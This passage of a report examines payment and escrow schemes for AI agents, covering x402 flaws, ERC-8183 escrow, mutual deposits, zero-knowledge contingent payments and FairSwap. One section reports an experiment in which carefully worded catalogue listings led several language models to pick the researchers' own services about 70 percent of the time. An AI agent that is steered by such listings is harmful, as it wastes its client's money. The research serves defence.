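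### When one payment buys too much, or nothing

Researchers have also found flaws that can cost an honest client or provider money even if the other side did not initially plan to cheat.

The best-documented flaw lets a client receive several deliveries for one payment. The token's contract accepts each authorisation only once, but a provider's web server may answer several copies of the same request before the payment settles. Hwang and Choi, in *Exploiting the Two-Phase Gap in the x402 Protocol for Autonomous AI Payments*, tested seven public services by sending each one ten simultaneous copies of a paid request. Five services delivered once, a demonstration site delivered four or five times, and a data service delivered between two and ten times. The blockchain recorded one payment in every case.

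Li and colleagues saw a larger effect at a service on a test network, which in the worst round answered 248 of 1,000 copies of a request for a single payment of a tenth of a cent. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* reports a smaller effect. The researchers' own service, which used Coinbase's facilitator, delivered twice for one payment in three of 50 rounds. These differences suggest that the flaw depends heavily on how a service handles simultaneous requests. The remedy, well known from ordinary web shops, is for the server to mark the payment as used before delivering anything, in a single step that no other request can interrupt. When Li and colleagues added such a record to their own test service, the duplicates disappeared.

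Because the signature doesn't name the service, a payment for one item can also unlock another at the same price. This worked in all 100 trials in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*. The provider still gets paid, but the client may get around a stock limit or an access restriction. None of Coinbase's four official software kits reliably checked for this, and 331 of the 868 hosts in its service catalogue offered several items at the same price. The paper's fix is to include a hash of the whole request in what the client signs.

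A client can also pay and still be refused the service. Anyone who sees the authorisation in transit, such as the operator of a logging service, can submit it before the facilitator does. Li and colleagues tried this with a live service on a test network. The transfer went through, the facilitator's own attempt then failed, and the service asked for payment again. The money had reached the account the client named, so nobody stole it, but the client got nothing in return. The researchers propose that only a facilitator named in the client's signature be allowed to submit the payment. A slow blockchain can cause a similar result without an attacker if the facilitator stops waiting and reports a failure shortly before the transfer succeeds.

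Li and colleagues report that up to 5.18 percent of deliveries went unpaid when a provider delivered before the payment was final. For this figure, they assumed that 5 percent of recent payments would be reversed, although they observed no reversals on the public test network. The experiment therefore shows how many deliveries could go unpaid at that reversal rate, but not how often reversals happen.

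Their test of web caches is more direct. Servers and networks keep recent responses in a cache to save work. With caching switched on and no instruction to treat paid content differently, the common web server nginx gave the paid response to all 1,000 clients that hadn't paid. When the provider marked the response as private and not to be stored, none of the 1,000 got it. None of the three software kits the researchers audited added this mark automatically.

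### Services that don't know their price in advance

The length of an AI service's answer, and therefore its cost, isn't known in advance. For such cases, x402's "upto" scheme lets the client authorise a maximum payment and the provider collect the actual cost afterwards. The client's allowance is visible on the blockchain, but it isn't reserved for a particular request.

*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* tested this on a service run by the company Thirdweb. Fifty simultaneous requests each passed the check against the same small allowance. The service answered all of them, but only four payments succeeded, leaving about 98 percent of the delivered value unpaid. In another test, the facilitator checked payments faster than it would settle them. All 50 clients got answers, but only five paid. The suggested repairs are to lock the maximum before starting work, which is a form of escrow, and to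 turn requests away when the facilitator can't settle them.

Little money is at stake so far. Ling and colleagues found only 11 receiving addresses that advertised "upto", which together had earned at most about $1,041 through x402.

A provider that always gets paid may still set the wrong price if its model does work the client can't see. Suppose the same visible answer can cost the provider anywhere from 1 to 9 cents. A price of 1 cent is fair for an easy request but lets a hostile client cause nine times the cost it pays for. A price of 9 cents prevents that loss but overcharges an easy request ninefold. At any price in this range, the largest possible overcharge factor multiplied by the largest possible underpayment factor is nine, so the best compromise is 3 cents, where both factors are three. A provider can do better only by changing or revealing the hidden cost.

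### Winning the client with a better description

A client can lose money by picking the wrong provider from a catalogue, a choice it makes before the first payment message. Li and colleagues built a copy of an x402 service directory with 12 categories. For each query, a search program produced a shortlist of ten services and a language model chose one. The researchers then added their own services and counted how often the model picked them.

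MiniMax-M2.7 chose a single listing with a carefully written name and description 71.8 percent of the time, GPT-5.3 chose it 69.4 percent of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 chose it 68.8 percent of the time. Random choice among ten listings would have picked it 10 percent of the time, so the wording had a large effect. The similar results across models suggest that switching models wouldn't help much.

The researchers also added ordinary-looking listings under different names. One listing won 27.5 percent of the choices. Five together won 60.2 percent, only about 10 points more than five entries in a list of ten would win at random. The effect depended on competition. Five fake listings won 93 percent of choices in document generation but at most 20 percent in the crowded cryptocurrency category.

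In April 2026, one domain accounted for 77.5 percent of the 13,760 services in a registry that the researchers examined. They recommend checking descriptions, making mass registration harder and stopping any one provider from filling the shortlist. These measures give whoever runs the registry more control over which providers get business.

### Paying a little at a time

Paying in instalments is practical only when transaction fees are low, as they now are on Base. The fees for all 136.7 million payments that Ling and colleagues counted came to about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. At that rate, the fees for ten instalments on the cleaning job would total less than three cents, but the fee for a one-cent lookup would still be about a quarter of the price.

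A payment channel avoids most of these fees. In a simple one, the client locks money in a smart contract and then sends the provider signed statements of how much it may collect. Each new statement replaces the last, and only the final one needs to go to the blockchain.

Suppose the Chicago client locks $10 and splits the file into 100 batches of 400 rows, at 10 cents each. The client signs a statement for 10 cents, receives and checks the first batch, then signs a statement for 20 cents in total, and so on. If the provider disappears after receiving the third statement, it can collect 30 cents for two batches of work. The client loses 10 cents and gets the remaining $9.70 back when the channel expires. If the client paid after each batch instead, the provider would risk 6 cents of work. As with other instalments, the provider also needs to have something worth at least 6 cents to lose outside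 the deal.

*A402* assumes Ethereum fees at which 100 separate payments would cost $94. Opening and closing a channel would cost about $2 at the same fees, or somewhat more because the contract does more than a simple transfer.

Channels have drawbacks. The client's deposit is tied up, and a client that uses fifty providers needs fifty deposits. The provider must collect before the channel expires. If money can flow both ways, either party may also try to close the channel with an old statement that favours it, so the contract has to allow time for the other party to produce a newer one, and that party must be online to notice the attempt. Opening a channel is hardly worth the trouble for a single small job with a stranger.

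A metered stream applies the same idea to an AI service that charges by the token. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* proposes settling payment at regular checkpoints while the model writes and stopping the output if a payment fails. With a checkpoint every 1,000 tokens, the provider could lose at most a tenth of a cent per interruption, and in 100 tests it lost half that on average. Combined with two other defences, the checkpoints stopped all 500 attempted attacks and added 28 milliseconds to a typical request.

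More frequent checkpoints reduce the possible loss but cost more. If a reply has *T* tokens priced at *π* each and every checkpoint costs *c*, an interval of √(*Tc*/*π*) tokens minimizes the sum of the possible loss and the checkpoint costs. For a reply of 2,340 tokens at a ten-thousandth of a cent per token, with checkpoints that each cost as much as an average payment on Base, the best interval is about 2,470 tokens, which is longer than the reply. Cheap AI services therefore need a payment method that costs much less per step than a blockchain transfer.

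### The Machine Payments Protocol and Lightning

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), built by the payment company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, also uses the 402 reply. According to the data company Dune, MPP's "sessions" let a client approve a spending limit once and then make many tiny payments without a blockchain transaction for each. A session works like instalments if the client pays only as results arrive. The provider is safe only if the money behind the limit is locked, since otherwise a client could promise the same money to several providers. MPP also has a version for cards, which brings back the card network as an intermediary. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports that MPP settled about $25,000 in 115,000 transactions, or about 22 cents each, in its first few weeks from mid-March 2026.

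Lightning is a network of payment channels for bitcoin. In L402, a protocol that uses Lightning for web requests, the provider's 402 reply contains an invoice and an access token. Paying the invoice gives the client a secret number, which it sends back with the token as proof of payment. The client doesn't need a channel with the provider, because the payment can pass through other people's channels if each has enough capacity. Every step depends on the same secret, so a stranger along the route can't keep the money instead of forwarding it. L402 makes small payments cheaper, but the client still pays before it receives the service, as in x402's settle-first order, so it isn't protected from a provider that takes the money and sends nothing.

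### How much of the traffic is real

The largest usage figures count all payments, regardless of who made them. Grigera Naón reports that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis put the total on Base at more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87 percent were for less than 10 cents. The company's head of research expects exponential growth. But *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* found that monthly x402 payments peaked in late 2025 and had declined by May 2026, which a running total cannot show because it never falls.

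Ling and colleagues took every x402 payment they could identify on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million in all, and traced where the payers' money came from and where the recipients sent it. They classed 21 percent of the payments as fictitious, meaning that an account paid itself or the money circulated in a closed group. Three accounts made 27 million payments almost entirely to themselves in November 2025. Another 64 percent of all payments stayed within a group of linked accounts. In one such group, 337 accounts made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which returned 98 percent of the money to the account that had funded them.

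Payments within a group aren't necessarily fraudulent, since a company that manages agents' accounts for many customers could produce the same pattern while serving real demand. But such payments aren't evidence of trade between strangers. Only $187,861 demonstrably went to a service in the catalogue from a payer with no known link to it. The researchers' upper limit for genuine business is $20.3 million, which includes everything they couldn't prove fictitious.

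*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the company TRM Labs, estimates how much of the spending came from agents rather than ordinary scripts. It covers 198.9 million payments on three blockchains since May 2025, worth $52.7 million in total. Removing self-payments, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten customers left $25.6 million. Between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of this, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months, looked like spending by agents. The tests for agent activity look for small payments of varying size, so they miss an agent that keeps buying the same thing at the same price.

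Estimates for shorter periods differ just as much. Blockport's *AI Agent Payments Far Smaller Than Reported; Rails Gain Momentum* cites one published figure of $24 million for a 30-day period. The data company Allium Labs measured about $3 million, or $1.6 million without payments between accounts of the same owner. Hodge puts the monthly spending of likely agents in 2026 at $5,000 to $11,000.

Few sellers earn much from these payments. The 25,163 services that Coinbase's catalogue listed for Base in June 2026 used 811 receiving accounts. Of those accounts, 624 had ever received a payment, and their median lifetime earnings were $3.96.

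## Escrow and deposits

An escrow locks the client's payment before the work starts, then either releases it to the provider or refunds it, under rules both sides can read beforehand. For the $10 cleaning job, the client would lock $10 in a smart contract before the provider spends $6 on the work. If the contract pays only for good work, the provider earns $4 by doing the job well and $0 if it sends nothing, whereas under pay-first it could take the $10 without working. The client gains $5 and can no longer take the file without paying, which would have gained it $15 under work-first. Two strangers could therefore trade even if they never deal with each other again.

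How well escrow works depends on who reports to the contract whether the provider has done the work. If the client does, it can lie. Escrow has some effect even then, because a client that doesn't want to pay has to reject the work or let a deadline pass, and the ledger records either one. Without escrow, the client could just ignore the provider, and nobody else would notice.

### ERC-8183: three roles and six states

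*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a standard escrow for agents on Ethereum. It was still a draft in late November. The client creates a job and locks the payment, the provider submits the work, and the evaluator decides whether the provider gets paid. The client names a single account as the evaluator when it creates the job. That account can belong to an outsider or to the client itself, or it can be another smart contract that runs a check.

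A job starts as "open", becomes "funded" when the client locks the payment, and becomes "submitted" when the provider reports that the work is done. It ends as "completed", "rejected" or "expired". Only eight changes of state are possible:

| Change | Who can trigger it | What happens to the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Open to funded | Client | Moves from the client into the contract |
| Open to rejected | Client | Nothing, since no money is locked yet |
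| Funded to submitted | Provider | Stays locked |
| Funded to rejected | Evaluator | Goes back to the client |
| Funded to expired | Anyone, after the deadline | Goes back to the client |
| Submitted to completed | Evaluator | Goes to the provider, minus any platform fee |
| Submitted to rejected | Evaluator | Goes back to the client |
| Submitted to expired | Anyone, after the deadline | Goes back to the client |

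Crapis and colleagues give the evaluator sole power over submitted work so that the client can't take its money back once the provider has started. The deadline protects the client, who gets a refund if the provider or the evaluator disappears.

The client can leave the provider's name blank at first, for instance to collect bids, but must fill it in before locking the money. When it locks the money, it also states the price it expects, and the contract blocks the deposit if the provider has just raised the price. The sample code in the draft omits this check, but the separately maintained reference code includes it.

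The provider submits a short reference to the work, such as a hash of the clean file. The file itself is sent outside the contract, so the evaluator has to obtain it and check that it matches the hash. *The Rise of the Agent Economy, Part 2*, by the security firm CertiK, describes an evaluator contract that skipped this check, which would have let an attacker supply a link to a different file and have the evaluator judge that one instead.

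### When the provider works and isn't paid

The standard allows the client to be its own evaluator. The client can then receive the clean file, reject it and take back the $10. It ends up with $15 instead of $5 and the provider loses $6, as under work-first. The client needs the same incentive to be honest as before, such as a two-in-three chance of another deal with this provider.

A participant in the public *ERC-8183* discussion described the reverse case, in which a provider secretly controls the evaluator's account. The provider submits nothing useful, approves its own work and collects the $10, leaving the buyer no better off than if it had paid in advance. The ledger shows an ordinary completed job. A contract can require the provider and the evaluator to use different accounts, but it can't detect whether one person controls both.

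An evaluator can also harm the provider by failing to respond before the deadline. Anyone can then trigger a refund, even if the provider has submitted good work and the client already has the file. If the evaluator fails to respond with probability *s*, an honest provider's expected profit is 10(1 − *s*) − 6. This falls from 4 to 3 if one job in ten gets no response, and to zero if four in ten get none.

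*SoK* tested an unmodified ERC-8183 escrow on a local copy of Ethereum's software. Each job was to compute a document's hash, so the researchers knew every correct answer, and they scripted the evaluator's behavior. With an ordinary account as evaluator, the escrow paid for all 12 wrong answers but only eight of the 16 correct ones, because the evaluator rejected four and ignored four. When the evaluator was a program that recomputed the hash, and the provider could start it without anyone's help, the escrow paid for all 16 correct answers and none of the wrong ones. These results show what the escrow's rules allow, not how often real evaluators fail.

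If the evaluator misses the deadline, it can still approve the work until someone triggers the refund, so the result depends on which transaction the blockchain processes first. CertiK pointed out that the code gives neither priority. A client that wants to avoid paying can have its refund request ready at the deadline. The maintained reference code, described on the *ERC-8183* project page, now blocks refunds of submitted work for an hour after the deadline. Unibase's *ERC-8183 Settlement* describes another version with a grace period. A grace period helps if the evaluator is slow, but not if it never answers.

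The client can block payment less obviously through a hook, an optional extra contract that it chooses when it creates the job. The escrow calls the hook before and after most steps, for example to check the provider's identity or to post a rating afterwards. If the hook fails, the whole step fails. A client could therefore choose a hook that makes every approval fail, then wait for the deadline and collect its refund. CertiK found that this works even after the contract has sent the money to the provider, because a failure at the end of the transaction undoes the transfer. Crapis and colleagues exempted refunds from hooks so that nobody could trap the client's money, but gave the provider no similar protection.

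A careful provider therefore checks the evaluator, the hook, the deadline and who runs the contract before it starts work. The reference code accepts only hooks and tokens that an administrator has approved, which keeps out hostile hooks. But the administrator can pause all jobs and make emergency withdrawals during the pause. Strangers who use this version still rely on a central party, though it has no part in ordinary deals.

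### Objections and proposed changes

Early in the *ERC-8183* discussion, one developer objected that nothing in the proposal is specific to agents, since card companies have long done something similar. The objection is correct, and a blockchain couldn't apply separate rules to agents because it doesn't record whether a person or a program controls an account.

The same developer suggested that payment should be the default, because disputes ought to be rare. Moltlaunch's *task lifecycle* describes a marketplace that does this. If the client doesn't respond within 24 hours of a submission, the provider gets the money. The client can ask for a revision, which restarts the 24 hours. A provider can exploit this rule by submitting an empty file and hoping the client doesn't respond in time. This earns the provider more than honest work if more than two in five clients miss the deadline. When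 the client is its own evaluator, paying by default still seems the better rule, because the client can protect itself by answering on time, whereas under ERC-8183's rule a dishonest client can get the work for free by doing nothing.

Another dispute concerned the rule that rejection is final. A developer of Alkahest, an older escrow system, wanted rejected jobs to be able to return to the funded state, so that the provider could fix a small error or someone else could try. Later in the *ERC-8183* discussion, the standard's developers replied that the provider can revise its work before submitting it, that submission is a commitment to a final version, and that hiring a different provider is a new deal. Their rule is simpler, but it is harsh on a provider whose file has one badly formatted column, because the provider loses the whole $10 and the client may keep a file that needs a minute's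 repair.

The lack of any appeal worried more people. CryptoSlate's *Can crypto protect us against the growing web of economic AI agents?* called the evaluator a potential bottleneck with the leverage of a platform. Participants in the discussion suggested an arbitrator who could review the evaluator's decision, or a standard way to ask outside services whether two accounts seem independent. One implementation instead draws the evaluator at random from accounts that have posted deposits, with better odds for larger deposits, so the client can't choose itself. A provider that controls a tenth of the deposits would still judge about a tenth of its own jobs, unless the contract recognises the account and draws again.

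ERC-8210, a companion proposal that its developers explained in the *ERC-8183* discussion, would lock a deposit from the provider for each job. If a client paid for nothing because the provider and the evaluator colluded, it could claim against that deposit, but someone would still have to decide whether the claim was justified.

Escrow also works well with instalments. *feat* (2026), a code proposal from May 2026 by the developer yongqjn, adds partial payments to the reference code. The client would lock the full $10 at the start and release $1 after each of ten batches. The provider would know that the money exists, and if the client stopped paying, the provider would lose 60 cents of work instead of $6. If the client didn't release a payment, the provider could file a claim for the evaluator to approve.

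### Escrow for x402 payments

Escrow can also fix a weakness in x402's "upto" scheme, which doesn't reserve the maximum payment that the client authorises. Fortytwo's *x402Escrow* describes a contract, deployed on Base and another blockchain, that locks this maximum before the service starts. When the service finishes, its operator reports the actual cost, and the contract pays that amount and returns the rest to the client. If the operator doesn't report a cost by the deadline, the client gets the full amount back.

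Locking the maximum price in advance protects the provider against a client that has already spent the money. The client gets less protection, because the operator alone decides how much to take, up to the maximum. For an AI request that could cost between 1 and 9 cents, the client has to lock 9 cents, and a dishonest operator can take all of it for an answer that should cost 1 cent. That risk may be acceptable for a few cents, but with a large maximum it amounts to paying first.

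Another code proposal, *feat* (2026) by the developer CarsonRoscoe, describes an escrow that works like a payment channel, for clients that call the same service many times. It was a draft on a test network in April 2026.

### Early use

Developers have described only small deployments. The team that draws evaluators at random reported in the *ERC-8183* discussion that its test network had resolved three jobs by spring 2026, two with payment and one with a rejection. In the third job, the evaluator's scoring system reported that it had too little data for a trustworthy verdict. The evaluator could only approve or reject, so it approved, and it concluded afterwards that it should have been able to put such cases on hold. The team also proposed paying evaluators for rejections, because a fee paid only on completion gives them an incentive to approve.

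A participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion said CardZero, a wallet for agents, was the first live deployment they knew of. Its developer still recommended keeping less than $100 in each wallet until outsiders audited the code. The developer also wanted wallets to refuse jobs due in less than a day, because short deadlines cause failures that look like the provider's fault. The sample code accepts any deadline more than five minutes ahead.

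Network fees make escrow too expensive for the smallest jobs. In the *SoK* tests, the evaluator's approval alone used 81,523 units of gas, or about $3.26 at the Ethereum prices that *A402* assumes. Creating, funding and submitting the job cost extra. Fees are much lower on some other networks, but *Accidentally built ERC-8183* (2026), a post by the operator of a running job market, still recommends an ordinary credit account for tasks worth less than a dollar and escrow for larger ones. Whoever runs that account becomes an intermediary. The post also warns that fake providers arrive sooner than expected and that defences against them are painful to add later.

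### Deposits in place of an evaluator

Two strangers can avoid choosing an evaluator if each locks more than the price. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) describes a contract of this kind. For a price of $10, the client and the provider each lock $20. If the client confirms delivery, it gets $10 back and the provider gets $30, which is its own deposit plus the price. If the client never confirms, all $40 stays locked. With a file worth $15 to the client and $6 of work, the results are:

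| What happens | Client | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Provider delivers, client confirms | +5 | +4 |
| Provider delivers, client refuses | −5 | −26 |
| Provider sends nothing, client confirms | −10 | +10 |
| Provider sends nothing, client refuses | −20 | −20 |

A client that has received the file gains 5 by confirming and loses 5 by refusing. A provider that expects the client to confirm only after delivery earns 4 by delivering and loses 20 by not delivering. As long as the provider expects this, both sides are honest and nobody has to judge the work.

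But this expectation is doubtful, because confirming gets the client $10 back whether or not the file has arrived. A client that has received nothing loses $10 by confirming and $20 by refusing, so if it cares only about money, it confirms. The provider can foresee this, so it would send nothing and make $10. The client can foresee that too, so by backward induction it never locks its money. Raising the client's deposit doesn't help, because it makes a false confirmation more attractive by the same amount as a true one. The 2021 paper used Coq, a program for checking proofs, to prove that the contract works correctly if both parties follow the protocol, but it did not prove that they have an incentive to follow it.

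The deposits still help if some clients would rather lose another $10 than reward a cheat, or if their software never confirms a missing file. If a share *r* of clients refuse to confirm, a provider that sends nothing expects to earn 10 − 30*r* dollars, so honest work pays at least as well when *r* is 0.2 or more. If only the client had locked a deposit, *r* would have to be at least 0.6.

An alternative is to stop the client's own report from affecting its refund. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) describes an escrow for online auctions, designed by Witkowski, Seuken and Parkes, in which a buyer's rebate depends on what other buyers report. This gives the seller a definite reason to be honest. Buyers lose nothing by telling the truth, but they gain from it only if the escrow has information on how much sellers differ in ability. The method also needs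 several buyers per seller, which a new provider doesn't have.

### Extortion, idle money and accidents

Mutual deposits let each side threaten the other. After receiving the file, the client can demand a separate payment of $12 before it confirms receipt. Withholding confirmation would cost the client $10 and the provider $30, so the provider may give in. A client that always carries out its threat profits if at least about 46 percent of providers pay. The provider can also send nothing and remind the client that it can get $10 back only by falsely confirming receipt.

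The scheme also ties up $40 for a $10 deal. For a job that takes an hour, the interest lost on $20 at 5 percent a year is only about a hundredth of a cent. But a provider that runs 100 jobs at once needs $2,000 in deposits, and an agent with no earnings yet may be unable to afford the deposit for its first job.

Accidents are expensive because the contract penalizes a crash like a theft. If a share *f* of honest jobs fail after the provider has done the work, and clients refuse to confirm, the provider expects to earn 4 − 30*f* dollars per job. Its profit drops from $4 to $1 if one job in ten fails, and to zero at about 13 percent. Such failure rates are possible. In another *SoK* test, eight language models each attempted eight document-hashing jobs. All 64 attempts computed the right hash, but nine of the final answers broke the required format, and a strict escrow would have refunded the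 client. One small model produced eight of the nine, so a provider could avoid most of these failures by choosing its model carefully.

Deposits also do not stop a party that wants to do damage. A client that takes the file and refuses to confirm ends up only $5 worse off than if it had never made the deal, but the provider loses $26. Raising the client's deposit makes the attack more expensive, but if the provider's deposit rises too, the provider loses more.

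### A contract that can check the complaint

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, proposed that the contract compare the delivered file with a known hash, so that a client's complaint counts only when it is true. Earlier mutual-deposit systems, such as BitHalo and BitBay, released the deposits if both parties were satisfied but had no way to settle a dispute.

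The provider publishes a contract with the price, the file's hash and a number for this sale, and locks a deposit. The client locks the price and a deposit of its own. The provider then signs the file together with the sale number, encrypts the package so that only the client can read it, and sends it outside the blockchain. The client decrypts the package and computes the file's hash. If it matches the published hash, the client accepts, the provider gets the price and both get their deposits back. If it doesn't match, the client can send the signed package to the contract as evidence.

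With a price of $10 and deposits of $2 each, a client that receives the right file gains $5 by accepting. If it complains anyway, the hash matches, so the contract pays the provider and takes the client's deposit, and the client gains only $3. It also gains $3 if it does not respond, because its $12 stays locked forever. If the provider signed and sent a wrong file, the client loses $10 by accepting but loses nothing by complaining, since the contract returns its money and takes the provider's deposit. Unlike in the scheme without a check, the client's best choice depends on what it received.

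Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari conclude that honesty on both sides is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that neither party would gain by abandoning at any point in the game. They say this holds for any deposits above zero.

However, the analysis leaves out a provider that sends an unreadable package without a valid signature. The client then has no evidence, and the paper has it forward the package to the contract, which destroys both deposits and the payment. The client loses $12 this way, but it would lose only $10 if it accepted the worthless package and recovered its $2 deposit. A provider that knows the hash of a published file but doesn't have the file could therefore send rubbish and collect the payment. The contract deals well with a provider that signs the wrong file, but for one that sends rubbish, it relies on the client's willingness to take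 the larger loss, as the simpler scheme does.

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari acknowledge other limits. They don't cover parties that accept a loss to hurt someone, and they assume that transaction fees are negligible. Decrypting a disputed package on the blockchain may be too expensive, in which case the contract would need an outside service that both sides would have to trust to do it.

The biggest restriction is that the client must know the right hash in advance. This is realistic for a published dataset or a piece of software, but nobody can know the hash of the clean menu file before someone has cleaned it. The provider could do the work first and then publish the hash, but a match would only show that it had delivered that file, which could still contain invented prices.

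## Exchanging payment for a result that a computer can check

A client that can't know the hash of the clean file in advance may still be able to write a program that checks whether a file is good. If the provider agreed to leave missing prices blank, the program can check that every price in the result also appears in the original row, that all dates have the same format and that no row appears twice. A file with invented prices would fail. If a smart contract could apply this program, it could release the $10 only for a file that passes, and nobody would have to trust an evaluator.

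Sending the file to the contract would be simplest, but anyone could then read it on the blockchain, and storing it there would be expensive. Eckey (2020), in *Blockchain Scalability through Secure Optimistic Protocols*, put the fee for storing one megabyte on Ethereum at more than €250. Cryptographers have therefore looked for ways to let a contract enforce the exchange without receiving the file.

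### A payment that reveals a key

The basic tool is a hash lock. The provider encrypts the file with a key *k* and sends the client the encrypted file and *y*, the hash of *k*. The client locks $10 in a contract on a blockchain, which acts as the third party that a fair exchange needs. The contract pays the provider for publishing a number whose hash is *y*, or refunds the client if the provider hasn't done so by a deadline, such as a day later. To collect the money, the provider has to publish *k*, which lets the client decrypt the file. Other people can see *k* too, but they don't have the encrypted file.

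A hash lock alone doesn't stop the provider from encrypting rubbish, publishing the key and keeping the $10. Gregory Maxwell, who proposed this kind of sale in 2011, solved this problem with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The provider proves that the file it encrypted passes the client's program and that *y* is the hash of the key that decrypts it. The client checks the proof before locking any money.

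Bitcoin Core's *zero knowledge contingent payments announcement* (2016) describes the first such sale on the Bitcoin network. Maxwell, in California, paid Sean Bowe, who was at a conference in Barbados, a tenth of a bitcoin for the solution to a 16-by-16 Sudoku. Making the proof took about 20 seconds on a laptop, and checking it took a few milliseconds. Maxwell needed a program that could check a solution, which is much easier to write than one that can find one.

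The method works better for a solution the seller already has than for work done to order. The Lisbon provider would have to spend $6 on the work before the client locked any payment. The client could then offer $1 instead of $10, and the provider would be better off accepting, because nobody else wants the file. To prevent this, the client has to lock the full price before the work starts, in a contract that can check the proof itself. Bitcoin's simple scripts can check a hash but not this kind of proof.

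### How a buyer could look without paying

The proof system in the Sudoku sale needs a set of public parameters. The buyer generated them, because a dishonest seller who did so could prove false statements. *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited* (Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues, 2017) showed that a dishonest buyer could cheat too. The researchers chose malformed parameters that let them learn the value of a Sudoku cell from the seller's proof without paying.

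Of the several repairs proposed, those that needed little computation failed. *WI is Not Enough* (Fuchsbauer, 2019) describes a buyer that alters one parameter so that the proof is valid only if a particular bit of the solution is zero. The buyer learns the bit by checking whether the proof is valid. A seller can prevent this by checking every parameter, but for the Sudoku sale that took more than an hour, compared with about a minute for the original protocol. Generating the parameters jointly took more than three hours. Some later designs avoid such parameters.

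A different problem arises when the client pays to learn a fact. Suppose a client pays a storage company to show that it still has the client's files. If the company first proves that it can show this, the client already has the evidence it wants and can leave without paying. A software company that offers a reward for bugs can do the same, because just knowing that a bug exists may be enough to make it delay a release.

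Campanelli and colleagues suggested using two hash functions. The company computes *y* from its key with the first function if it has the files, and otherwise with the second. The proof shows that the company followed this rule but not which function it used. The payment lock accepts only a key that gives *y* under the first function, so the client learns that the company has the files when the company collects the money. Fuchsbauer found that the proof system they chose could still leak this before payment, so this method also needs the check of every parameter, which takes a lot of computation.

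### FairSwap: proving a mistake

*FairSwap* (Dziembowski, Eckey and Faust, 2018) removed the need to prove that the file is correct. Its contract pays the provider unless the client proves that something is wrong, which takes much less computation.

The provider runs the client's checking program on the file and records the result of every step. It encrypts the file and the record, sends both to the client, and gives the contract short hashes that prevent the provider from changing them later. The client locks the payment in the contract, and the provider publishes the decryption key. The client then decrypts both and repeats the check.

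If the file contains the same row twice but the provider's record ends with "passed", the record must include a step that compares two identical rows and gives the result "different". The client sends the contract that step's inputs and output, with evidence that they came from the provider's record. The contract repeats only that step, finds that the output is wrong and refunds the client. If the client doesn't complain before a deadline, the provider can collect the money, so a client that is offline until then pays for a bad file.

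Eckey reports fees of about €0.56 for an honest exchange, even of a one-gigabyte file, and about €1.07 for judging a dispute. These fees depend heavily on the price of gas. An honest exchange used about 1.15 million units of gas, which would cost $46 at the Ethereum prices assumed in *A402*. Putting the contract on the blockchain accounts for 91 percent of that cost, so two parties who reuse the contract would pay about $4 for each later exchange, but strangers who trade only once would pay the full amount. The exchange takes at least four rounds of blockchain transactions, or a few minutes on Ethereum.

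Complaints also make part of the file public. *Privacy-preserving FairSwap* (Avizheh, Haffey and Safavi-Naini, 2022) points out that a client with a correct file can demand a discount by threatening to file a false complaint. The client would lose the dispute and pay in full, but some of the provider's confidential data would stay on the blockchain permanently. A dishonest provider can also put the client's personal details into a bad file so that the client hesitates to complain. The paper's protocol prevents the leak by splitting each value into random pieces, so that the few pieces in a complaint reveal nothing, but this requires more computation.

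### Repeating the work under a deposit

Sometimes the client pays for a particular computation, such as a named language model's answer to a question, and wants to be sure that the provider hasn't substituted a cheaper model.

One remedy is to let other people repeat the work. A developer of AgentChain, a system built for this purpose, described how it works in Ethereum's ERC-8004 discussion. The client locks the price, and the provider locks a deposit and returns the result. Anyone can dispute the result for the next 24 hours, or up to 48 if the network is busy. The challenger and the provider then divide the computation into eight parts, find the first part where their results differ, and repeat the process on that part until they reach a single step. Eleven rounds are enough to find one step among 4 billion. The contract runs that step, and the side that was wrong loses its deposit. AgentChain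 can also report the outcome to ERC-8004's validation registry.

The threat of losing a deposit deters cheating only if someone repeats enough of the work to catch it. If one $10 job in ten is checked, a provider that saves $6 by faking a result must stand to lose $60 when caught, the $10 price plus a $50 deposit.

However, there may be no one willing to check the results. If repeating a job costs $6 and catching a fake earns a checker the $50 deposit plus the $10 price, checkers break even when one job in ten is fake. If providers cheat less than that, checkers lose money and stop, which makes cheating profitable again. A client can avoid this by always repeating a random tenth of its jobs, which costs an average of 60 cents per job.

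Outsiders can't check a language model's output by rerunning the model if its owner keeps it secret. Even when they can rerun it, the same model can produce slightly different numbers on different hardware, so an honest provider could lose a dispute over a rounding difference. *DiFR* (2025) proposes a way to check a model's output despite this variation.

### Proving the computation

A provider can instead supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the promised program. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments*, a design that its developer tested in 2026, makes an x402 payment depend on such a proof:

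1. The provider quotes a price and identifies the exact program it will run.
2. The client signs a payment authorisation that covers every detail of the request, so nobody can use it for a different service.
3. The provider sends the answer, usually in under a second.
4. The provider then spends 2 to 22 seconds making a proof that this program produced this answer from the client's input.
5. In one transaction, an escrow contract checks the proof, pays the provider and publishes the answer.

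If no valid proof arrives by the deadline, the client can take its money back. The client doesn't have to trust a facilitator, because only the contract can release the payment. The provider bears the risk of a crash, because the client gets a refund if the proof is late, even if it already has the answer.

A request cost about 1.8 cents on a test version of the Base network, which is negligible for a $10 job but nearly twice the price of a one-cent lookup. Funding many requests in advance and checking eight proofs together reduced gas by about 84 percent. On ordinary hardware, the method can handle models with up to a few tens of millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That is enough for a program that sorts messages into categories, but not for large language models, which have billions.

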